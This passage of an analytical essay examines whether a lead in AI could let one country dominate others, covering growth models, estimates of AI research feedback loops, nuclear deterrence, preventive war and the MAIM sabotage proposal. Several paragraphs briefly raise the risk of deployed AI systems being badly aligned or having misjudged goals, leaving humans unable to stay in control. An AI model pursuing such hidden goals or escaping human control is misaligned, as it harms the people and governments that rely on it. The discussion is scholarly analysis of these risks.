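| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When the follower began strong denial earlier, at a smaller gap, it prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion. A real government would find this difficult because it would have to act while the leader's advantage still looked ordinary.

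### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so these percentages reflect that choice of range and are not probabilities. A positive λx always makes the lead widen, and five-eighths of the range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs diverged by assumption. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged, and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap.

Anyone who thinks the range is too generous can weight the two groups differently. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without. If everything else in the model stays the same, the overall share depends on the chance that technology reinforces itself:

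| Chance that λx is positive | Share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

Sytsma's range for the size of λx is also partly guesswork. He starts with an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months and that automating AI research would speed this up three to six times. He takes a speed-up of four and assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. That gives an upper limit of 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. He cites evidence for the half but none for the quarter. If an eighth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.26.

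The derivation also multiplies the 0.5 by the existing gap, even though the 0.5 is already an estimate of how fast the leader would pull away each year. The result matches the estimate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is twenty times as good, the equation makes the leader pull away three times as fast as the estimate implies.

The finding that denial barely works against an intelligence explosion is partly built into the model as well. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can turn a positive value negative only in the lowest 12% of the positive range. A policy that cut off most of the leader's chips might do far more. The 92.8% figure for the other cases comes from only about 82 runs. Oddly, the model has the follower restrict the leader's chips, whereas in practice the United States, which is ahead, restricts China's supply.

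Runs can also count as "diverging" when the gap is small. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. An income gap that small would not give anyone control over the international order.

The model probably favours the leader too much because it assumes that catching up is no easier for a follower that is further behind, although in reality such a follower has more left to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. He also assumes that AI can replace people in every job, but argues in an appendix that relaxing this assumption would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

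The two-economy design leaves out allies and third countries. An American lead in hardware depends on allies' factories, and those allies could demand a share of the gains or sell to both sides. Countries outside both blocs could pool their resources with the follower's. The model also assumes that AI systems do what their owners intend. Moving fastest could lose the leader its advantage if it deployed badly aligned systems across its economy, and stopping to fix them would give the follower time to catch up.

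After these corrections, a useful conditional result remains. A lead usually becomes overwhelming within 20 years if technology is self-reinforcing, but otherwise it seldom does, though it can still widen. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether AI advances have begun to speed up AI research.

### Does AI research already reinforce itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing whether an early AI lead widens or fades. It examines when progress in AI would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. This requires a strong enough loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

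They measure the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Multiplying three of them gives the strength of the loop:

loop strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability

If the loop strength is below 1, progress with a fixed number of people and chips gradually slows. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady percentage rate, and above 1 it accelerates. If two countries have equal resources and the loop strength is above 1, the leader's better AI makes it improve faster. Sytsma's λx is then positive, provided that this advantage outweighs what the follower gains by copying. Below 1, the follower gains ground even if it copies nothing.

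Two of the three terms can be estimated from existing data. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The effect of algorithms on capability, measured on Epoch AI's general index, is about 6.5. The loop therefore reaches a strength of 1 if each point on the index raises research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Based on what companies report about their engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That puts the loop strength at about 0.6, too weak to sustain an acceleration, although they think it has been rising.

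The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The paper takes its figure for algorithms from a study that found a threefold yearly improvement, but it also lists a tenfold estimate. Using the tenfold figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the present 9% would already be enough. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort now grows much faster than before. If effort grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold is about 23%.

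In a note that METR (2026) published in July alongside an earlier version of the paper, two of the economists called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They also said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Companies' own figures show a large change in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to letting agents write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that code per person at Anthropic had risen eightfold by 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an engineer who produces eight times as much code may test only slightly more ideas. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues find this figure hard to interpret because it is self-reported.

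In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR later found that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled within a year. That doubling could be the start of an explosion, or it could come from a feedback loop, with AI speeding up AI research, that is too weak to sustain itself. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop strength of 0.6 eventually yields about two and a half times the progress in algorithms that more researchers and experiments would produce without the loop. At that strength, the acceleration would fade if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

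As long as the loop is too weak to sustain itself, a follower with similar resources can expect to catch up. But the leader can stay ahead by adding chips faster than the follower, and based on current production figures, the United States and its allies can do that.

The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improved that process until it needed no computing, training would still need half as much as before, and the gains would stop there. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is better at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, than at designing new kinds of model. Experiments are another possible limit. One estimate they cite is that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments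 and 10% on final training runs, and AI researchers with more ideas would need more chips to test them. A spurt could still give the leader a temporary advantage large enough to use, so rivals could not safely ignore it.

Outsiders can check little of this. When METR assessed a February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a confidential document with some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues say they found no data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, which would help determine how strong the loop is. A government assessing a foreign rival would know even less.

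### Could one country outgrow all the others?

An economy could also reinforce its own growth through ordinary production, Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. With AGI and capable robots, a country could spend its output on machines that do the work of people, and those machines would produce more output to spend. Rich countries today cannot simply turn their income into more workers in this way. Davidson thinks growth would then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

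Under superexponential growth, the larger of two economies pulls away from the smaller. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

in which Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest start with 40% and grow at 4%. After ten years the first bloc has 69% of world output, after fifteen years 86%, and after sixteen 93%. The equation gives infinite output before year 17, so it can describe only a limited period.

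Because other countries can trade with one another, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other three-quarters could outgrow it. Davidson thinks a share above half is within reach. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would bring the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

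Cutting off trade would be painful, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that the leader could separate gradually or accept a large but brief loss. If everyone's output fell by two-thirds, the leader would keep its share of the total, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years.

Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, that followers copy the leader. An American company with superhuman AI would want to sell its services in Germany, whose factories and workers the AI could direct. Competing American companies would want the same customers. German factories might then build the first generation of advanced robots, which would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies to make very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a country could probably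 outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends its controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter disagreed, arguing that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems do all the research, because there would be no employees to carry secrets to a rival and no jobs for human spies to take. The commenter thought even a small country could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good answer to the concern that research methods would leak, but it doesn't address what rivals could learn from the products a leader sells. A customer can train a model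 on the answers it buys, and can take apart a robot. A leader that sold nothing would keep its secrets but give up the income that was supposed to make it dominant.

Outgrowing the world would not by itself make the lead permanent. Davidson expects the leader to reach the limits of technology eventually and stop growing, after which the others would catch up, unless the leader had used its temporary advantage to take something they cannot copy. His main example is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could keep that share even after others had the same technology. Davidson deliberately leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

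Davidson also considers whether a company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's productive capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before competitors caught up, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since come to expect somewhat faster growth, but he still calls the outcome unlikely.

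### Invention or adoption

Sytsma and Davidson both start with a leader that turns its technical lead into a larger economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that this step is automatic. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies (ones with uses in many industries, such as electricity or the computer) across their economies. In his view, these were often not the countries with the most impressive inventions.

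In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy without matching German science, because its firms adopted machine tools and standardised parts in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. It did not, Ding argues, because the United States was better at using computers throughout its economy.

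Ding attributes much of the difference to skills. Spreading a general-purpose technology requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to a particular factory or office, and a country can have brilliant researchers but too few of these engineers. The process also takes decades. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but American factories did not get most of their mechanical power from electric motors until about forty years later, partly because owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit.

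Sytsma's model assumes that the country with better technology never starts behind in deployment or hardware, because the head starts φ, ξ and ψ are never negative. In reality, one country can lead in technology while another leads in deployment. If one country's technology is twice as good but the other gets twice as much effective labour from its AI, Sytsma's equation gives them equal incomes. Each country's lead then helps it gain the other kind, and the outcome depends on whether technology or deployment reinforces itself more strongly. China, with its factories and industrial robots, might hope to lead in deployment, although Ding thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI.

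So far, the evidence on adoption supports Ding's view of the timing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These effects are tiny compared with the growth Sytsma and Davidson describe, even though AI models have been improving very quickly.

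But Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to install. Engineers had to redesign factories around the electric motor, for example. An AI system that could do any engineer's job might be able to plan the new layout, write the software and train the staff, and a country could run more copies of it instead of waiting for universities to produce graduates. Today's systems cannot do this reliably, so the survey does not refute Sytsma, whose model begins when AI can replace any worker. Until then, a follower with good engineers and well-run firms can hope to benefit from AI about as much as the country that invented it. After that, it would also need enough chips to run its own AI engineers.

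## Whether an AI lead could overpower nuclear-armed rivals

A leader that became a hundred times as rich as its rival would still face the rival's nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, including the United States, China and Russia. To dictate terms to such a state, a leader could try to destroy its weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or make threats that work even though the rival can retaliate. Disarming the rival or stopping every weapon it launched would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Threatening a rival that kept its weapons would give the leader a smaller advantage, and how much smaller would depend on what it demanded.

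### The case that AI could break deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. States protect this capability mainly by hiding weapons on submarines at sea and on launchers that move by road.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Rendall and colleagues cite him among the writers who think superintelligence might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence.

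*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with much better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly disabled a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance as well and could decide its rivals' fate. The paper lists several developments that might erode deterrence: sensors that can find submarines throughout the ocean, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back, and elaborate deceptions that leave its commanders unsure what is happening. There may be other weapons that no one can yet foresee. The paper likens a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who overthrew the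 Aztecs. The comparison conveys the size of the gap, but the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state, could not retaliate against their attacker's homeland.

Much of this case depends on the speed of research. A thought experiment in a paper on OpenAI's website supposes that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. Ten years later, navies would have a century's worth of advances. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have been deployed, but methods for detecting it would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers had to expect by the end of its service life.

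The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leader in AI could then quickly and cheaply build what it needed for a disarming strike, and a state with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. The foundation's tenfold figure is a forecast, while OpenAI's is an assumption made for the sake of argument.

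### Why countermeasures might be enough

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary more because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army than because of the size of their explosions. To undo that, AI would have to make possible either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon expects neither, because the threatened state would respond to each attempt with countermeasures, many of which do not require advanced AI.

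| Route to dominance | What the leader would have to achieve | Countermeasures in Fearon's chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden weapons | Locate and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment | Decoys, dispersal, bombers in the air, submarines in new places |
| Missile defence | Stop nearly every warhead | More missiles, decoys, unpredictable flight paths, delivery without missiles |
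| Cyber attack | Disable weapons or the systems that command them, and keep them disabled | Stricter separation from outside networks, codes on paper |

A disarming strike has many parts that must work together the first time. If it needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the strike would succeed only about 37% of the time. Planners can add spare missiles and sensors so that no single failure ruins the strike, and Fearon accepts that an attacker might tolerate minor breakdowns. But he doubts that anyone, even with AI, could reliably estimate the chance of success.

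A cyber attack looks cheaper, but breaking a rival's communications disarms it only until they are repaired. The attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon admits that damage to the weapons themselves might last longer. A state that feared losing contact with its forces could also automate part of the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It would make an attack on their leaders less useful, but it would also make an accidental war more likely.

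Missile defence also doesn't protect against nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Even with a perfect missile shield, a country leading in AI would have to block every other way of delivering a bomb.

The Foundation for American Innovation's argument applies here because these countermeasures take time and money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missile with one warhead costs $20 million, an interceptor costs $10 million, and the defender needs four interceptors for each incoming object. Stopping a missile then costs twice as much as building one. If AI cuts the leader's costs to a tenth and leaves the rival's unchanged, stopping the missile costs only $4 million, and the leader can easily outspend the rival. But if the rival adds decoys at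 $1 million each and the leader's sensors cannot tell them from warheads, the leader pays $4 million to stop each decoy. Cheaper production is therefore not enough unless the leader can also recognise decoys.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book Fearon draws on, argues that tracking hidden weapons may be beyond any computer. A machine would have to combine readings from many imperfect sensors, and results in computer science imply that some versions of this problem are intractable. But such results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. A good approximation might still find most of a rival's submarines, and whether that would be enough depends on how much retaliation the leader could survive.

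The question of timing is harder for Fearon to answer. Separating a command system from outside networks might take months. He also passes on a suggestion to move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if they could no longer hide in the oceans, which would take years. He thinks states would restore their deterrents but acknowledges that the effort could be expensive and dangerous. If the leader in AI moved from a modest advantage to a decisive one within a year or two, its rival might be vulnerable for a while even though adequate countermeasures were possible.

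### How near to perfect the attack must be

Suppose that 100 of a rival's warheads survive a first strike and that the leader's defences have a 95% chance of stopping each one. On average, 5 get through. If the interceptions are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more likely, the chance that none gets through is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. The table gives the chance that no warhead arrives for other numbers.

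| Surviving warheads | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 95% | Defence stops 99% | Defence stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 5% | 74% |

A defence that would be excellent against aircraft or conventional missiles is a poor one against nuclear missiles, because a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city. For the same reason, a rival can restore its deterrent by protecting more warheads, even if none of them becomes harder to intercept.

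A first strike and a missile defence work better together than either does alone. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, roughly what public estimates gave China in 2025. If the strike destroys 90% of them and the defence stops 95% of the rest, 3 arrive on average, and the chance that none does is about 5%. The leader could raise that chance to 90% by destroying 98.7% of the warheads on the ground and stopping 98.7% of the remainder. Both rates would be extremely hard to achieve, but they are easier to imagine than the 99.98% that the strike or the defence would need by itself.

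It is doubtful that each interception would succeed or fail independently. The interceptors would probably share software, sensors and a method of recognising decoys, so whatever fooled one could fool them all. In the most extreme case, they would all succeed or all fail together. An average of 5 warheads out of 100 would still arrive, but there would be a 95% chance that none did and a 5% chance that all did.

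In a milder case, the defence usually stops 99.9% of warheads, but one time in ten the rival has a trick that cuts this to 51%. The average number that get through is again about 5. The leader now has an 81% chance of stopping every warhead and a 10% chance of being hit by about 49. Correlated failures therefore make complete success much more likely than 0.6%, but they also make failure far worse.

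The leader would also need to know in advance which kind of defence it had, and it could learn very little from tests. If it stopped all of 100 test missiles, it still could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its defence misses 3% of the time. Such a defence would have only about a 5% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. To show that the miss rate was no higher than 0.1%, the leader would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and even those could not include the rival's secret countermeasures. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* makes the related point that in an AI arms race, no competitor can confidently predict its rivals' new weapons or the outcome of a war in which both sides use adaptive AI.

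A leader would not need to be certain of success before attacking, since governments have risked nuclear war before. How much risk it would accept depends on what it expects to gain or avoid. A 10% chance of losing several cities is far too much to risk for a border adjustment, but a government might accept it if it expected to rule the world forever, or to live forever under its rival's rule if it did nothing. Belief in permanent lock-in therefore lowers how reliable an attack has to be before a government would attempt it.

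Fearon thinks a premeditated strike would still be unlikely, since few leaders would think the advantage justified the danger. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

### Can anyone set limits on a superintelligence?

These calculations all assume that the leader's weapons are better versions of familiar ones. Supporters of the dominance claim can reply that a superintelligence would do something nobody has thought of. Fearon accepts that his argument fails against some imaginable powers. He has no countermeasure to propose if AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders or the officers who operate its weapons, although he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems. He also thinks that people can no longer discuss policy sensibly once they assume AI could have any power consistent with physics. Racing to acquire such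 powers would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough to let citizens trust their own government with them.

He therefore proposes some limits on what AI can do. It cannot break the laws of physics. It cannot predict a general's choice between two lines of attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It cannot forecast single events that depend on many unrecorded details, such as whether a particular war will escalate. It also cannot remove the conflicts of interest among the many people and organisations that must carry out a plan.

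These limits on forecasting give rivals only partial protection. A submarine captain who chooses a route by tossing a coin can stop an AI system from predicting the submarine's position, but not a sensor from detecting it wherever it goes. The limits offer more support for Fearon's argument, because they apply to the AI leader's own estimate of whether its attack would succeed.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that humans can reason at all about whether an artificial superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that such a system "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Human speculation about the question might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's doubts about the value of defining something that nobody can yet conceive of, because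 viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine and biological warfare still became a real danger.

This is a good argument against ruling out a decisive advantage, but it does not show that one is likely. If we don't know what a superintelligence could not do, we can't say that it could disarm China either. The gorilla comparison adds some positive evidence, since humans came to dominate every less intelligent species. But gorillas never had weapons that could destroy human cities, or AI systems of their own a few months or years behind. Rendall and colleagues also mention in their footnotes that AGI could make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

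Rough estimates of whether an AI lead could overpower a nuclear rival depend heavily on how likely godlike superintelligence is. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would let its owner disarm a nuclear rival nine times in ten. Without it, they put the chance of disarming the rival at 2%. Their total is about 11%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the godlike case. Someone with the same other estimates who gave godlike superintelligence a 50% chance would arrive at 46%. No experiment so far can show which total is closer to the truth.

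Even if a superintelligence could disarm a rival, its owners could not check the plan themselves or rehearse it. They would have to risk their cities by trusting a system whose reasoning they could not follow and whose goals they might have misjudged. Rendall and colleagues think the real question in such a world is whether humans would remain in control at all.

### Pressure on a rival that keeps its weapons

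Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He argues that a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by limited nuclear use. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of forces. In a dispute over whether a government survives, that government will usually bid more than a foreign power that wants to remove it.

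Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, and the American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. That gap is larger than the one China would face against an AI leader with an economy a hundred times its size. In Fearon's view, nuclear weapons nevertheless make the Kim family's government quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not noticeably helped the United States stop the weapons programme or North Korea's other hostile policies.

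North Korea is a strong example, but its nuclear weapons may not be the only reason it has avoided invasion. It can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, as Fearon notes, and it has a powerful neighbour in China. No one invaded it between 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. Still, the example shows that an enormous economic lead does not automatically let a state command a small, poor one.

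A leader might still do a great deal with what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. Fearon expects AI to help states take or hold territory against non-nuclear opponents, and marginal territory even against some nuclear-armed ones. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. An AI system that could protect its owner's networks while disabling the enemy's communications would be a large advantage in such a war, at least in the short run. But if both sides could penetrate each other's systems, neither would know whether its own would work when needed, which might make both more cautious.

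Alex Weisiger, who studies war at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks even these gains are easy to overstate. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, separates the value of better decisions from that of faster ones. Better decisions are worth less than they seem because opponents learn to be unpredictable. If an attacker must choose one of two mountain passes and the defender tosses a coin to decide which to guard, the attacker meets the defender half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. AI might find the best gamble available but could not make it safe. Weisiger's example of a brilliant plan that was also a gamble is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, in which a quicker French and British response could have cut off the attacking army.

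Speed could matter more, for example if swarms of drones overwhelmed a defence before people could react. Weisiger responds that in Ukraine, both sides have met the growing use of drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Any system that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI would have to replace its equipment constantly, and its strength would depend on its factories. This is a sound objection to the idea that intelligence alone could win a war, but a leader with enough factories could attack through both mountain passes at once. Weisiger's argument therefore applies best to a country that leads in AI models but not in production.

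*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, traces how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. It cautions that AGI does not automatically bring dominance. A country has to deploy its systems at scale, and the systems have to do their tasks at a worthwhile cost. If an AI system can plan a convoy for $500 and an officer can do it for $200, the army gains little until the AI's price falls. A company might reach AGI years before armies, ministries and factories put it to enough profitable uses to change the balance of power.

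Military organisations add their own delays. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, AGI would have to be integrated into military capabilities to produce strategic surprise. Fearon similarly points out that to field a brilliantly designed drone swarm, people would have to build factories, sign supply contracts, organise training and make thousands of small decisions, many of them disputed. He suggests that the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient may gain the largest military benefit, and that doing so depends more on government and society than on AI. Very capable robots would shorten some of these delays, but only once they existed in large numbers.

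Military victory would not guarantee political control either. Weisiger observes that the United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the governments it wanted. He thinks AI-generated propaganda might even harden resistance, because people would dismiss any message that favoured the occupier. He expects similar trouble if a state somehow gained a reliable nuclear monopoly, since nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which did not win Soviet acceptance of the Baruch Plan. A leading state whose machines could police a conquered country without local help would face fewer of these problems.

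How much a leader could extract from a nuclear-armed rival therefore depends on what it demands. A government would probably risk a great deal to keep its weapons, its AI industry or its hold on power, so a leader would need something close to the ability to disarm the rival before it could impose rules that took these away. Few governments would risk a nuclear war over technical standards, shipping rules or voting shares in a bank, so the leader could use trade, money and conventional military strength to get its way on those. More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, although some are protected by an ally's. A leader could set the rules for most of these states while China or Russia, or the United States if it had lost the race, kept its own.

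## What rivals would do before a lead became decisive

In the months or years before a leader became able to disarm its rivals, they could still sabotage its AI projects, attack it or join forces against it, and they would know that their chance was passing. The leader could try to reassure them by promising not to abuse its future power, but it would face what political scientists call a commitment problem, because nobody could hold it to the promise once it had that power. Rivals might therefore act early even if the leader was sincere.

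### When an early attack pays

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes two states that bargain over a stream of benefits while power shifts from one to the other. The declining state could fight now and secure a large share, so to prevent war the rising state has to promise it at least as much in later years. By then the rising state will have the upper hand, and if the shift is large and fast enough, it is certain to want to break its promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it fights while it still can. Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in crises where each side gains by striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

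In an invented example, a leader and a rival currently split 100 units of benefit a year equally, and both look 20 years ahead. The leader's new AI will be ready in a year, and the rival expects to get only 10 units a year from then on. If the rival goes to war now, it loses 400 units in the fighting and has an even chance of taking all the benefit for the whole 20 years.

war now = 0.5 × 20 × 100 − 400 = 600

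waiting = 50 + 19 × 10 = 240

The rival does better by attacking. Even if the leader handed over all 100 units in the first year, the rival would get only 290 in total by waiting. If the leader would also lose 400 units in a war, each side would get 600 on average by fighting, so both would prefer 20 years of equal shares, which would give each 1,000. But they cannot rely on such an agreement, because the leader would gain 40 units a year by breaking it.

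The decision depends on how badly the rival expects to do after the shift.

| Share the rival expects after the shift | Value of waiting | Attack pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 40 a year | 810 | 190 |
| 30 a year | 620 | 380 |
| 20 a year | 430 | 570 |
| 10 a year | 240 | 760 |
| −50 a year (the rival fears destruction) | −900 | 1,900 |

A rival government that expected only to become poorer would accept that rather than risk a nuclear war, which would be far worse than losing most disputes. It might risk war if it expected the leader in the AI race to destroy it.

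The speed of the shift also matters, because the two sides can strike a bargain during a slow shift that a sudden one would rule out. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war starts at 50% and falls by only 2 percentage points a year. On average, fighting this year would win it half of the 2,000 units at stake, or 1,000. Fighting next year would win it 48% of the 1,900 left after this year's 100, or 912. The losses from war are the same in either year, so waiting a year leaves the rival 88 units worse off. The leader can give it that much out of the year's 100, and can keep making such transfers as the rival weakens.

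The rival also has to guess whether the lead will become decisive. If a decisive lead would cut the rival's share to 10, anything less would leave it at 50, and the war cost is 400, the rival should attack only if it thinks a decisive lead is more than about 53% likely.

Ordinary economic growth seldom shifts power quickly enough to create this danger. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces research by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that dangerous shifts usually come from a state's own decisions, such as building a nuclear weapon. A state that expects its rival to see the project and attack has good reason not to begin. They argue that preventive wars therefore happen mainly when the rival cannot see clearly what the state is doing.

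### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the rivals' fear to keep the peace. Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with espionage. They could then move on to covert sabotage, such as having a hacker or a bribed employee spoil a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities would come last, though Hendrycks and colleagues think the strikes would probably be unnecessary.

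Sabotage is tempting because a rival would lose far less by it than by going to war. In the example above, suppose the rival loses 50 units through sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, and delays the leader's AI by five years. The rival then gets 50 units instead of 10 in each of those years and ends up 150 units ahead. Any delay longer than fifteen months would leave it better off.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the United States and China, because the leading country cannot protect its AI projects. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They use this reasoning to argue against an American "Manhattan Project"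 for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had suggested. China could watch the site by satellite, many of the researchers would be Chinese nationals, and Beijing would respond before the project finished.

The threat can deter only if rivals can see a dangerous project, can disable it, and agree with the leader about what counts as dangerous. In a study for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised objections to the proposal that cover all three conditions. Mazarr has since restated those objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

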